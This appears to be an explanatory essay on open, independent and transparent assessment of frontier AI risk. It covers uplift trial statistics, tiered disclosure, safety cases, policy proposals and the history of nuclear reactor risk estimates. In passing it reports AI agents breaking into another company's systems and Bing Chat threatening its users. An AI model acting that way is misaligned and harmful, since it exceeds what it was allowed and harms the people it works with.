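# Open, scientific and transparent assessment of AI risk, and its models in nuclear power, biosecurity and aviation

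## What makes a risk assessment open, scientific and transparent

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with a technology, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Formal systems for it developed in nuclear power, laboratory research on dangerous microbes, and aviation. AI has no formal system as old as these. The companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) choose most of the tests for dangerous abilities, run many of them and write the reports that the public reads. Many scientists, campaigners and legislators want outsiders to share in that work, and want it done openly and with scientific methods.

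### Hazard, risk and dual use

The standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define a hazard as a property or condition that can cause harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A vial of smallpox virus is the same hazard in a locked freezer as on a bus, but the risk is far smaller in the freezer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out these definitions and notes that ISO also defines risk more broadly, for general use, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition includes unexpected benefits as well as harms. Work on safety uses the narrower one.

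Risk management is the process of deciding what to do about a risk. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into planning, identifying what could cause harm, analysing the likelihood and severity of that harm, judging whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it. Strictly speaking, risk assessment consists of only identification and analysis. Judging acceptability is a different kind of task. For example, a virologist can estimate how many untrained people could grow a virus with a model's help, but expertise in virology isn't enough to decide how many would be too many.

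Dual-use technology is technology or knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. Reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, is used in vaccine research but could also be used to make a weapon. Libraries and search engines already offer some help with such work, so assessors usually ask about marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

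In this vocabulary, a model's dangerous ability is a hazard. The risk it poses depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and what else an attacker would need. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) warns that a developer may underestimate a risk by ignoring the motives of malicious users, or overestimate it by ignoring the obstacles that society puts in their way.

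### Four properties that people run together

A call for "open" assessment usually combines four separate demands. Openness concerns who may take part, for instance by submitting evidence or running a test. Scientific quality requires stated methods, reproducible results and reported uncertainty. Transparency concerns what the assessors disclose and to whom. Independence concerns who pays for the assessment and who controls its text.

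An assessment can be open, scientific or transparent without being the other two. A hearing on a planned chemical plant is open if any resident may speak, even if nobody measures anything and the firm keeps its accident figures to itself, pays for the hearing and writes the minutes. A company's careful trial of its own product can be good science even if the company lets no outsider near it and publishes nothing. Such secrecy is a real danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the energy and asbestos industries promoted their products as benign while their own internal research contradicted them.

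An assessment can be transparent without being scientific or independent. For example, a developer could publish every detail of a bad test that used eight of its own staff as subjects and had no comparison group. STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, measures the quality of the reporting rather than the test, so a poor test could in principle earn full marks. Independence is also insufficient by itself. A state inspector who spends a day at a site, follows no stated method and files a sealed opinion is independent, but the assessment is neither scientific nor transparent.

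Independence is a matter of degree. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It registered its plan in advance, and the people judging the results did not know which participants had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the design. The trial was therefore more independent than a company's trial of its own model, but less independent than one in which industry has no seat on the board.

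### Levels of disclosure

Transparency needs dividing further, because a developer can separately disclose or withhold a test's method, its data, its result, and the reasons for the decision that followed. Many of STREAM's 28 criteria concern method and result, such as the number of test questions, the safeguards active during testing, and the uncertainty of the score. Others concern the reasons for the decision, including what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

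The audience matters as much as the content. Some details of a weapons-related test are an information hazard, meaning that harm could come from the spread of true information. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement alongside. Such an arrangement is a form of tiered access. For a trial involving dangerous biology, it might look like this:

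| | Public | Vetted experts | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Design, group sizes, comparison group, pass mark | Full instructions and grading rules | The same, plus exact model settings |
| Data | Totals for each group | Transcripts and individual scores | All records, on demand |
| Result | Size of the effect and its uncertainty | Results for each step of the task | The same, before release |
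| Reasons for the decision | Conclusion, and what would have changed it | Disagreements over the evidence | Full record of the decision |

Disclosure laws now settle part of this allocation for some developers. The Active Site trial shows why the row for data is more than a formality. The published account coded 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them finished it, which suggested that the obstacle was manual skill. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported an outside review of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had attempted anything that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that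 the original coding implied, and bad advice from the models becomes a larger part of the explanation. That also changes the forecast, since newer models may give better advice.

### How developers test frontier models

The basic tool is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a pathogen or break into a network. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from the model. An uplift study gives people a task with and without the model and compares how they do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what the same people could have done with a search engine. On this view, only uplift studies measure marginal risk, the risk a model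 adds beyond what people could already do without it. But a large uplift study can take months, and new models come out faster than that.

Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the model's own conduct. Anthropic judges that the model, without its safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

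A developer's response to such a judgment depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model Astra had reached its framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the framework required stronger safeguards.

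*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for regarding a system as safe enough to use in a particular setting. It covers one system, whereas a safety framework applies to all of a company's frontier models. A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until persuaded by the argument. The paper's illustrative objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. This resembles the figures used in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from the failure rates of a system's parts. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model with any confidence. Critics of safety cases in older industries say they give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge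 that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

AI companies have taken some steps towards this kind of assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its assessment of misaligned behaviour as numbered claims and sub-claims, with a section on limitations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

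### Checking a claim about novices

Suppose a developer reports that its model "does not meaningfully help novices" with a dangerous laboratory task. To check this, a reader would need the number of participants, a description of the comparison group, the size of the effect, a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) and the threshold, set in advance, for counting help as meaningful.

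Suppose a developer tests twenty novices, ten with the model and the internet and ten with the internet alone. Three succeed with the model and one without it. On a standard test of the kind Active Site used, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour 29% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the developer reports "no significant difference". Yet the best estimate is that the model tripled the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 24, so the data are compatible with the model cutting a novice's chance of success by more than half or multiplying it by twenty.

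Suppose the model does raise success from 10% to 30%. A trial of this size would detect the effect only about one time in seven. In about one such trial in five, the people with the model would do no better than those without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that such studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Here that would take roughly 95 people in each group.

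Active Site's trial was nearly that large, and it ran into the same trouble.

| | Invented trial | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 with AI, 10 without | 77 with AI, 76 without |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only, AI tools blocked |
| Success | 30% with AI, 10% without | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.37 to 24 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
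| Pass mark | None stated | Task criteria registered; no agreed level of "meaningful" help |

The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks modelling the production of a virus. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but almost nobody in either group did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Unlike the headline result, their finer measurements favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The evidence counts against a very large effect in mid-2025, but a modest effect remains quite likely.

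Whether that supports the developer's claim depends on the pass mark. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Active Site's whole interval lies below five, so by that standard the mid-2025 models did not meaningfully help with the full sequence. If the pass mark is a doubling, the trial is inconclusive. A developer free to set the pass mark after seeing the data could choose one that gives the result it wants. The choice is also a judgment about acceptable risk, which belongs to risk management. Once the pass mark is set, the proper procedure is an equivalence test, which requires the developer to show that the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand, not just fail to find a difference.

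The ratio can mislead when the comparison group is small. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite when nobody in that group succeeds, and take this as a sign that the model has given people a wholly new ability. But a group of ten with a true success rate of 10% has about a 35% chance of having no successes, so this sign would often appear even when some people could do the task without the model.

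A reader would also want to know what the task was. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials are compatible, since laboratory work takes more than advice on a screen. But a developer could cite either one, and many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought paper-and-computer tasks were a highly dubious substitute for real threats.

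Few published studies allow even this much checking. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether AI models help people with harmful tasks, most of them by developers. Four give no sample size. Four report a non-significant result without an effect size, including one with eight people in each group. Only one, an OpenAI study with 100 participants, released its data.

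## The argument for assessing AI risk in the open

### Who has asked for it

The first widely known call for open assessment of AI risk was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). The letter is best known for its demand that AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories also said that the laboratories should use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and that outside experts should audit and oversee those protocols. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause.

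Eighteen months later, while California was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, seventeen academics made a more cautious proposal. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that lawmakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy", a phrase they did not define. They also wanted more research on risks, more transparency from developers, perhaps a register of capable models, and an early-warning system based on laboratory tests and reports of real harm. They left open how much developers should tell the public, trusted outsiders and governments. An enlarged group took a firmer position on disclosure in a later version, published in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They recommended that governments make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, above all to the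 public, and legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

The demands of autumn 2026, which followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, go further still. On 16 September twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed it, want the government to set and enforce safety standards, independent auditors to examine models whether or not the companies agree, and Congress to leave stronger state laws alone. The next day the group's president, Carson (2026), argued in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that companies should also have to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, and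 to preserve the logs.

A month later Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, asked Congress in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* for a commission of legislators, former officials, developers, public-interest groups and independent experts. The commission would have six months to produce a first report. It would work out what the government must be able to do for itself, what developers and users of AI owe the public, how information about risks should reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird thinks independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review should begin at once, without waiting for the commission.

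The most detailed outline comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself be bound by it. Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Stanton (2026) set them out in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even an internal training run. Outside evaluators would work within each company with "roughly employee-like access". The last two principles would slow development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the outline a step in the right direction but thinks that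 reaching very low risk would require many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China.

Others have proposed an agency to investigate AI accidents, or a regulator like those for nuclear power. Nearly all of them want assessment to be independent. They disagree more about publication. The coalition asks for "transparent" evaluations, while Amodei would send the most sensitive information to evaluators and regulators. Few of them say much about scientific quality, such as how large a trial should be or who sets its pass mark.

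### The premises

The case behind these proposals has four premises, though their authors rarely write them all out:

1. Developers gain from favourable findings about their own models.
2. Nobody can check evidence that a developer keeps to itself.
3. Outsiders who do check find errors.
4. Those who expose people to a risk owe them the reasons for accepting it.

The premises about incentives, checking and errors support giving a competent outsider access to the evidence. They do not by themselves support publishing it, because a regulator with full access and a duty of secrecy could do the checking. The case for publication depends mostly on the moral claim about what people are owed.

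**Developers gain from favourable findings.** *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. The incentive can also affect what a company writes down. The paper quotes legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, since an opposing lawyer may later read the email to a jury.

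But developers can also benefit from a reputation for candour. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practice attracts staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy it. Companies do publish unwelcome findings, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Some critics suspect companies of publicising alarming findings because these advertise a product's power and may lead to rules that hurt competitors. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

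A developer has a stake in the result, which may bias its assessment towards reassurance or towards alarm. A reader who has only the developer's report can't tell which, and that is a good reason for an outside check. The Race to the Top doesn't remove the need for one. Amodei himself writes that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

**Outsiders cannot check private evidence.** The dispute is over whether they could make good use of it if they had it. The people who know a frontier model best work for its developer. Testing one takes specialist staff and a lot of computing power, and few independent bodies have both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that the framework relies on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. A government-run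 assessment could be faster, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

Lack of access is a poor objection, because developers control the access. Carson notes that when two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the July incident, they did so at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within limits it set. Researchers who get round a model's safeguards to measure how easily criminals could misuse it usually breach the developer's terms of service and can lose their accounts. Rules could change both the conditions on outside reviews and the penalties for this research.

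The objection that outsiders lack expertise is harder to answer. Outsiders do have some of the relevant knowledge. A virologist or a statistician, for example, can find faults in a biology trial without knowing how anyone trained the model. But outsiders will probably need months inside a developer before their judgment about loss of control over a model during training is worth much. This is a reason to give evaluators long-term posts rather than short visits, though an evaluator who stays for years may come to see things as the company does.

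There is good evidence that outsiders sometimes find errors. The outside review of Active Site's biology trial changed the likely explanation for its main result. Outsiders may also ask questions that standard tests leave out. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The agents dated from mid-2026 or earlier, and the researchers plan to repeat the exercise as models improve.

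But these are single cases, and reviews that find nothing wrong attract little notice. Nobody knows how often outside review of an AI assessment turns up a serious mistake, or how often the reviewers are wrong themselves. Outsiders may also share the developers' interests, and working at a university is weak evidence of independence. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists they examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

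**People are owed reasons.** The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that decisions about losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". People would be owed reasons even if every developer's assessment were accurate, because estimating a risk doesn't give experts special authority to decide that everyone else should bear it.

One objection is that representatives can receive the reasons on the public's behalf. Citizens do not read the intelligence that their governments act on, and few would read a technical report on a virology trial. Some of the evidence would also be dangerous to publish. But a government can state what risk it accepted, what benefit it expected and who disagreed without publishing a protocol. Publication can also help even if most of the public never read the document. The *Science* group observes that journalists, academics and civil-society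 organisations are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and they can't do so if the assessment is secret. On balance, this premise supports a general duty to publish conclusions and reasons, with exceptions that somebody has to justify.

### Speed, size and paperwork

Someone could accept all four premises and still think that open assessment would work badly. A common complaint is that review, especially large uplift studies, can't keep up with new models. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. But the center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's force would therefore depend on whether the center had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

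Amodei's outline answers part of this complaint by starting assessment earlier. If assessment begins when training does, and evaluators already work inside the company, they have more than the few weeks before a launch. A waiting period would give them more time still. Anthropic says it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving later models. Slow studies are also still useful, since a trial of last year's model gives a rough minimum for what this year's can do. But none of this settles what should happen when the evaluators run out of time. The developer could be allowed to release the model anyway, which would leave the public with the risk of a missed danger, or be made to wait, which would hurt the developer and give it a reason to help the evaluators finish.

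Critics also complain that disclosure rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and test staff over more revenue. Anthropic's support for such rules can therefore look self-interested. In a statement on SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law therefore adds little cost for those companies. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks.

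The usual way to limit the burden on small developers is to set a threshold. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from many of their provisions. Anthropic's federal proposal of June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. A small company may also train a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by building on someone else's, and an exemption based on revenue would leave that model unassessed. Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computing power are poor proxies for danger, but argue that wrongly including a firm does little harm when a rule requires only registration or paperwork.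 That is a reason to set low thresholds for simple duties such as reporting incidents, and higher ones for expensive duties such as large trials.

The complaint about paperwork is probably the most serious. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking the commitments in its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework, and vague commitments are hard to break. A report can also satisfy a legal duty while leaving out information readers need, such as the sample size. Anthropic (2026) accepts that transparency alone is "not sufficient", and its June proposal would add regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

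Casper and colleagues propose giving the documents to readers who have power over the developer. Regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a version from which the developer had removed sensitive passages. Courts could compare what a defendant had written with what its competitors had, and a company that skipped a test its competitors all ran would have to explain why. It is uncertain whether this would work for AI, because no jurisdiction they surveyed in February 2025 gave its courts that power. Even a dull report has some use, because it puts a dated claim on record that investigators can compare with what happened if there is an accident.

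### Waiting for evidence of marginal risk

Open assessment would produce evidence, but slowly, and people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. One side wants them to wait. Members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for practices "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that governments should create new rules only once they understand the marginal risk of AI relative to existing computer systems. These statements all appear in Casper and colleagues' survey of the debate, though the people who made them disagree about much else.

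Amodei, who now wants legislation, makes a stronger case for patience in a June 2026 essay. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form those dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have required the wrong tests and created a lot of useless compliance work. Amodei connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma also counts against waiting, since the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time its effects are clear.

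Marginal risk is a sensible standard for some purposes. Bommasani and colleagues recommend it because it helps show where AI creates a new problem. But the standard has two weaknesses as a condition for acting at all.

First, the baseline can move. Suppose that each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by half, compared with the previous model. A regulator who objects only when a model doubles its predecessor's chance would approve all five. But with the fifth model, success is about 7.6 times as likely as it was before any of them existed (1.5 to the fifth power). The right baseline depends on the decision. If the fourth model is already freely available, withholding the fifth prevents only the last increase. A legislature deciding whether society needs new defences should consider the total increase across all five.

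The second weakness is statistical, since even Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. If policy must wait for a clear result and most studies are too small to give one, it will be delayed whether or not the danger is real. Demanding good evidence is therefore reasonable only if somebody is also paying for studies large enough to provide it.

### The case against a high bar

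Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before governments act makes that evidence harder to get. Developers hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. A record without accidents is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. A government that waits for proof will tend to neglect the risks that the existing process is bad at finding.

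Casper and colleagues warn that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent decades arguing that more research was needed before anyone acted. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 proposal had unlisted industry ties, including a vice-presidency at Meta. The group later added a note saying that several members had unlisted affiliations, but gave no details.

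The historical argument is weaker than it looks because tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases precisely because their harms turned out to be real. Technologies whose predicted harms never arrived would support more patience. The industry ties are a reason to read the 2024 proposal with care, but it supports transparency requirements that would apply to some of the same companies.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering a model, assessing its risks or reporting an incident. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen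 process rules, including independent assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. In February 2025 Britain and the United States each had only one of the fifteen fully in place, a government AI institute, and none of the seven jurisdictions surveyed fully required independent assessment.

A simple calculation shows why the kind of rule matters. Let *p* be the probability that a risk is real, *H* the harm it would then do, *r* the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if

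*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

As an invented example, suppose a possible harm *H* of $100 billion has probability *p*. A disclosure rule that costs $50 million and prevents 1% of the harm is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. A ban that costs $5 billion and prevents 10% is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify the disclosure rule but not the ban. The disclosure rule also produces information about *p*, which helps with the later decision on the ban. The size of *H* matters most. If the harm is $10 trillion, the ban is worthwhile once *p* is above 0.5%. Much of the disagreement over standards of evidence is about *H*, because people who think AI could kill a large part of humanity want action on evidence that others find weak.

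Process rules have drawbacks that Casper and colleagues discuss only briefly. They call the downside of registering too many companies "practically negligible" but do not measure it, and Amodei's worry about useless compliance applies especially to paperwork. A duty to report known dangers can also discourage a company from looking for them unless the law requires it to look, though their list does include compulsory assessments. They respond to the complaint that disclosure leads step by step to heavier regulation by saying it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to do.

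The two sides have moved closer together on disclosure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53. The *Science* version of the 2024 proposal includes the warning about tobacco and fossil fuels, and calls for policy to speed up the production of evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in American state bills and international rules, including a written safety framework, its publication (often with redactions) and risk assessment. The dispute is now over substantive powers, such as a government power to stop a training run, which Amodei has proposed.

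### Assessing society's defences

Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, two of the academics behind the 2024 proposal, have since taken a position with Sayash Kapoor that fits neither camp. In their November 2026 essay they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change slowly, and think this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, including many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

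This is a change of emphasis for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI was not meaningful, because there were no past data to calibrate the estimates. They now want regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning of the effects. They treat the question as one that experiments can inform, though they have not endorsed anyone's probabilities.

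Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he directs most of his proposed scrutiny at developers. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one developer does. They therefore call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, the most neglected defence. On this view, assessors should examine society's defences as well as the models. They might find out, for instance, how quickly hospitals repair known faults in their software, or how reliably companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Much of that information lies outside AI companies, so outsiders could begin collecting it without a developer's permission.

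The weak point is timing. Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to be slow to adopt AI, and the same organisations will probably be slow to strengthen their defences. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears.

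## Nuclear power: published estimates of accident risk

Nuclear engineers faced the same shortage of evidence decades before AI developers did. In the 1950s some experts refused to put a number on the chance of a serious reactor accident. In 1975 the US government published a report that did, and within three years outside reviewers showed that the estimate was far less certain than the report's summary implied.

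### Secret estimates

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and setting the atmosphere alight. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run the risk. Early calculations were reassuring, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945.

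A year later three of its physicists, including Edward Teller, set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the heated air with the rate at which radiation would carry it away. If the losses were larger at every temperature, the reaction would die out. They found that the losses were always larger, though at the worst point only by a factor of about 1.6. Reaching that point would have taken bombs far bigger than any then planned, and a further effect would have widened the margin. They also wrote that the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

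LA-602 tries to show that the disaster was impossible and gives no probability for it. Known physics was nearly enough to show that, but it could not settle the safety of reactors, which also depends on thousands of parts and on the people who run them. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a safety committee under Teller. The committee wanted an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of a 250,000-kilowatt reactor, which needed five miles. A large modern reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles. The members defended the rule by saying that they knew too little to allow a smaller zone.

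The rule soon proved unworkable, and the AEC turned to deterministic design. The designer lists the accidents that seem credible, such as a burst cooling pipe, and shows that the plant would survive each of them, without having to estimate how likely they are. From 1953, General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors, tried to calculate the chance of a disaster, but in 1964 it admitted that it had failed. Its staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and its statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields.

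Congress needed to know how large an accident the government might have to insure. In 1957 the AEC responded with WASH-740, which estimated about 3,400 deaths in the worst case. The report had no method for estimating how likely such an accident was. Some of the experts consulted refused to give a probability because doing so would lend credence to the idea that one could exist.

In 1964 members of Congress asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to make the result less alarming. The AEC's head of reactor research had warned them that larger reactors might make the result worse, and it was worse. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, gives the new worst case as up to 45,000 deaths. To put this in context, the AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident. The estimates ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 million billion years,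 which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. AEC officials saw that the figures were not credible and blamed the difficulty of allowing for a single cause making several safety systems fail. They decided not to publish the update, partly because of how the public might react.

The update became public in 1973. WISE International credits a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety regulation, but the group's own *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a leak of what seems to be the same document. Senator Mike Gravel had asked to see the update in 1970. The AEC did not want to release it but could not ignore a senator, so it promised a new study.

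### Building a probability from parts

Probabilistic risk assessment gets round the lack of accidents by breaking an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Nobody in 1972 had seen the core of a large American commercial reactor melt, but pumps and valves had failed many times. The analysts work in this order:

1. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens.
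2. For each event they draw an event tree. It forks at every safety system that ought to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, so every route through the tree is a possible accident.
3. They estimate each system's chance of failure with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its causes. If any one of several faults would disable the system, their probabilities roughly add. If only a combination would, the probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent.
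4. They multiply the probabilities along each route and add up the routes that end in melted fuel.
5. For those routes they estimate how much radioactivity escapes, where the weather takes it and how many people live there.

Suppose a cooling pipe at a hypothetical plant bursts once in 1,000 years. To keep the core from melting, the plant then needs electric power, which fails one time in 10,000, and at least one of two emergency pumps. Each pump fails one time in 100, because its motor breaks (0.4%), a valve sticks (0.4%) or a technician has left it switched off (0.2%). Neither pump can run without power, so the event tree has no separate branches for the pumps when power fails. If the core melts, the containment, a sealed building around the reactor, fails to hold the radioactivity one time in ten.

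| Power | Pumps | Containment | Events per billion years, pumps independent | Events per billion years, 10% of pump failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | At least one works | Not needed | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| Works | Both fail | Holds | 90 | 973 |
| Works | Both fail | Fails | 10 | 108 |
| Fails | Both fail | Holds | 90 | 90 |
| Fails | Both fail | Fails | 10 | 10 |
| **All core melts** | | | **200** | **1,181** |

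If the pumps fail independently, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, and the core melts once in 5 million years. If one pump failure in ten instead has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a technician leaving both switched off, the chance of losing both is 0.001 from the shared cause plus 0.009 × 0.009 from coincidence. The total is about 0.0011, an elevenfold increase, and the core melts about once in 850,000 years.

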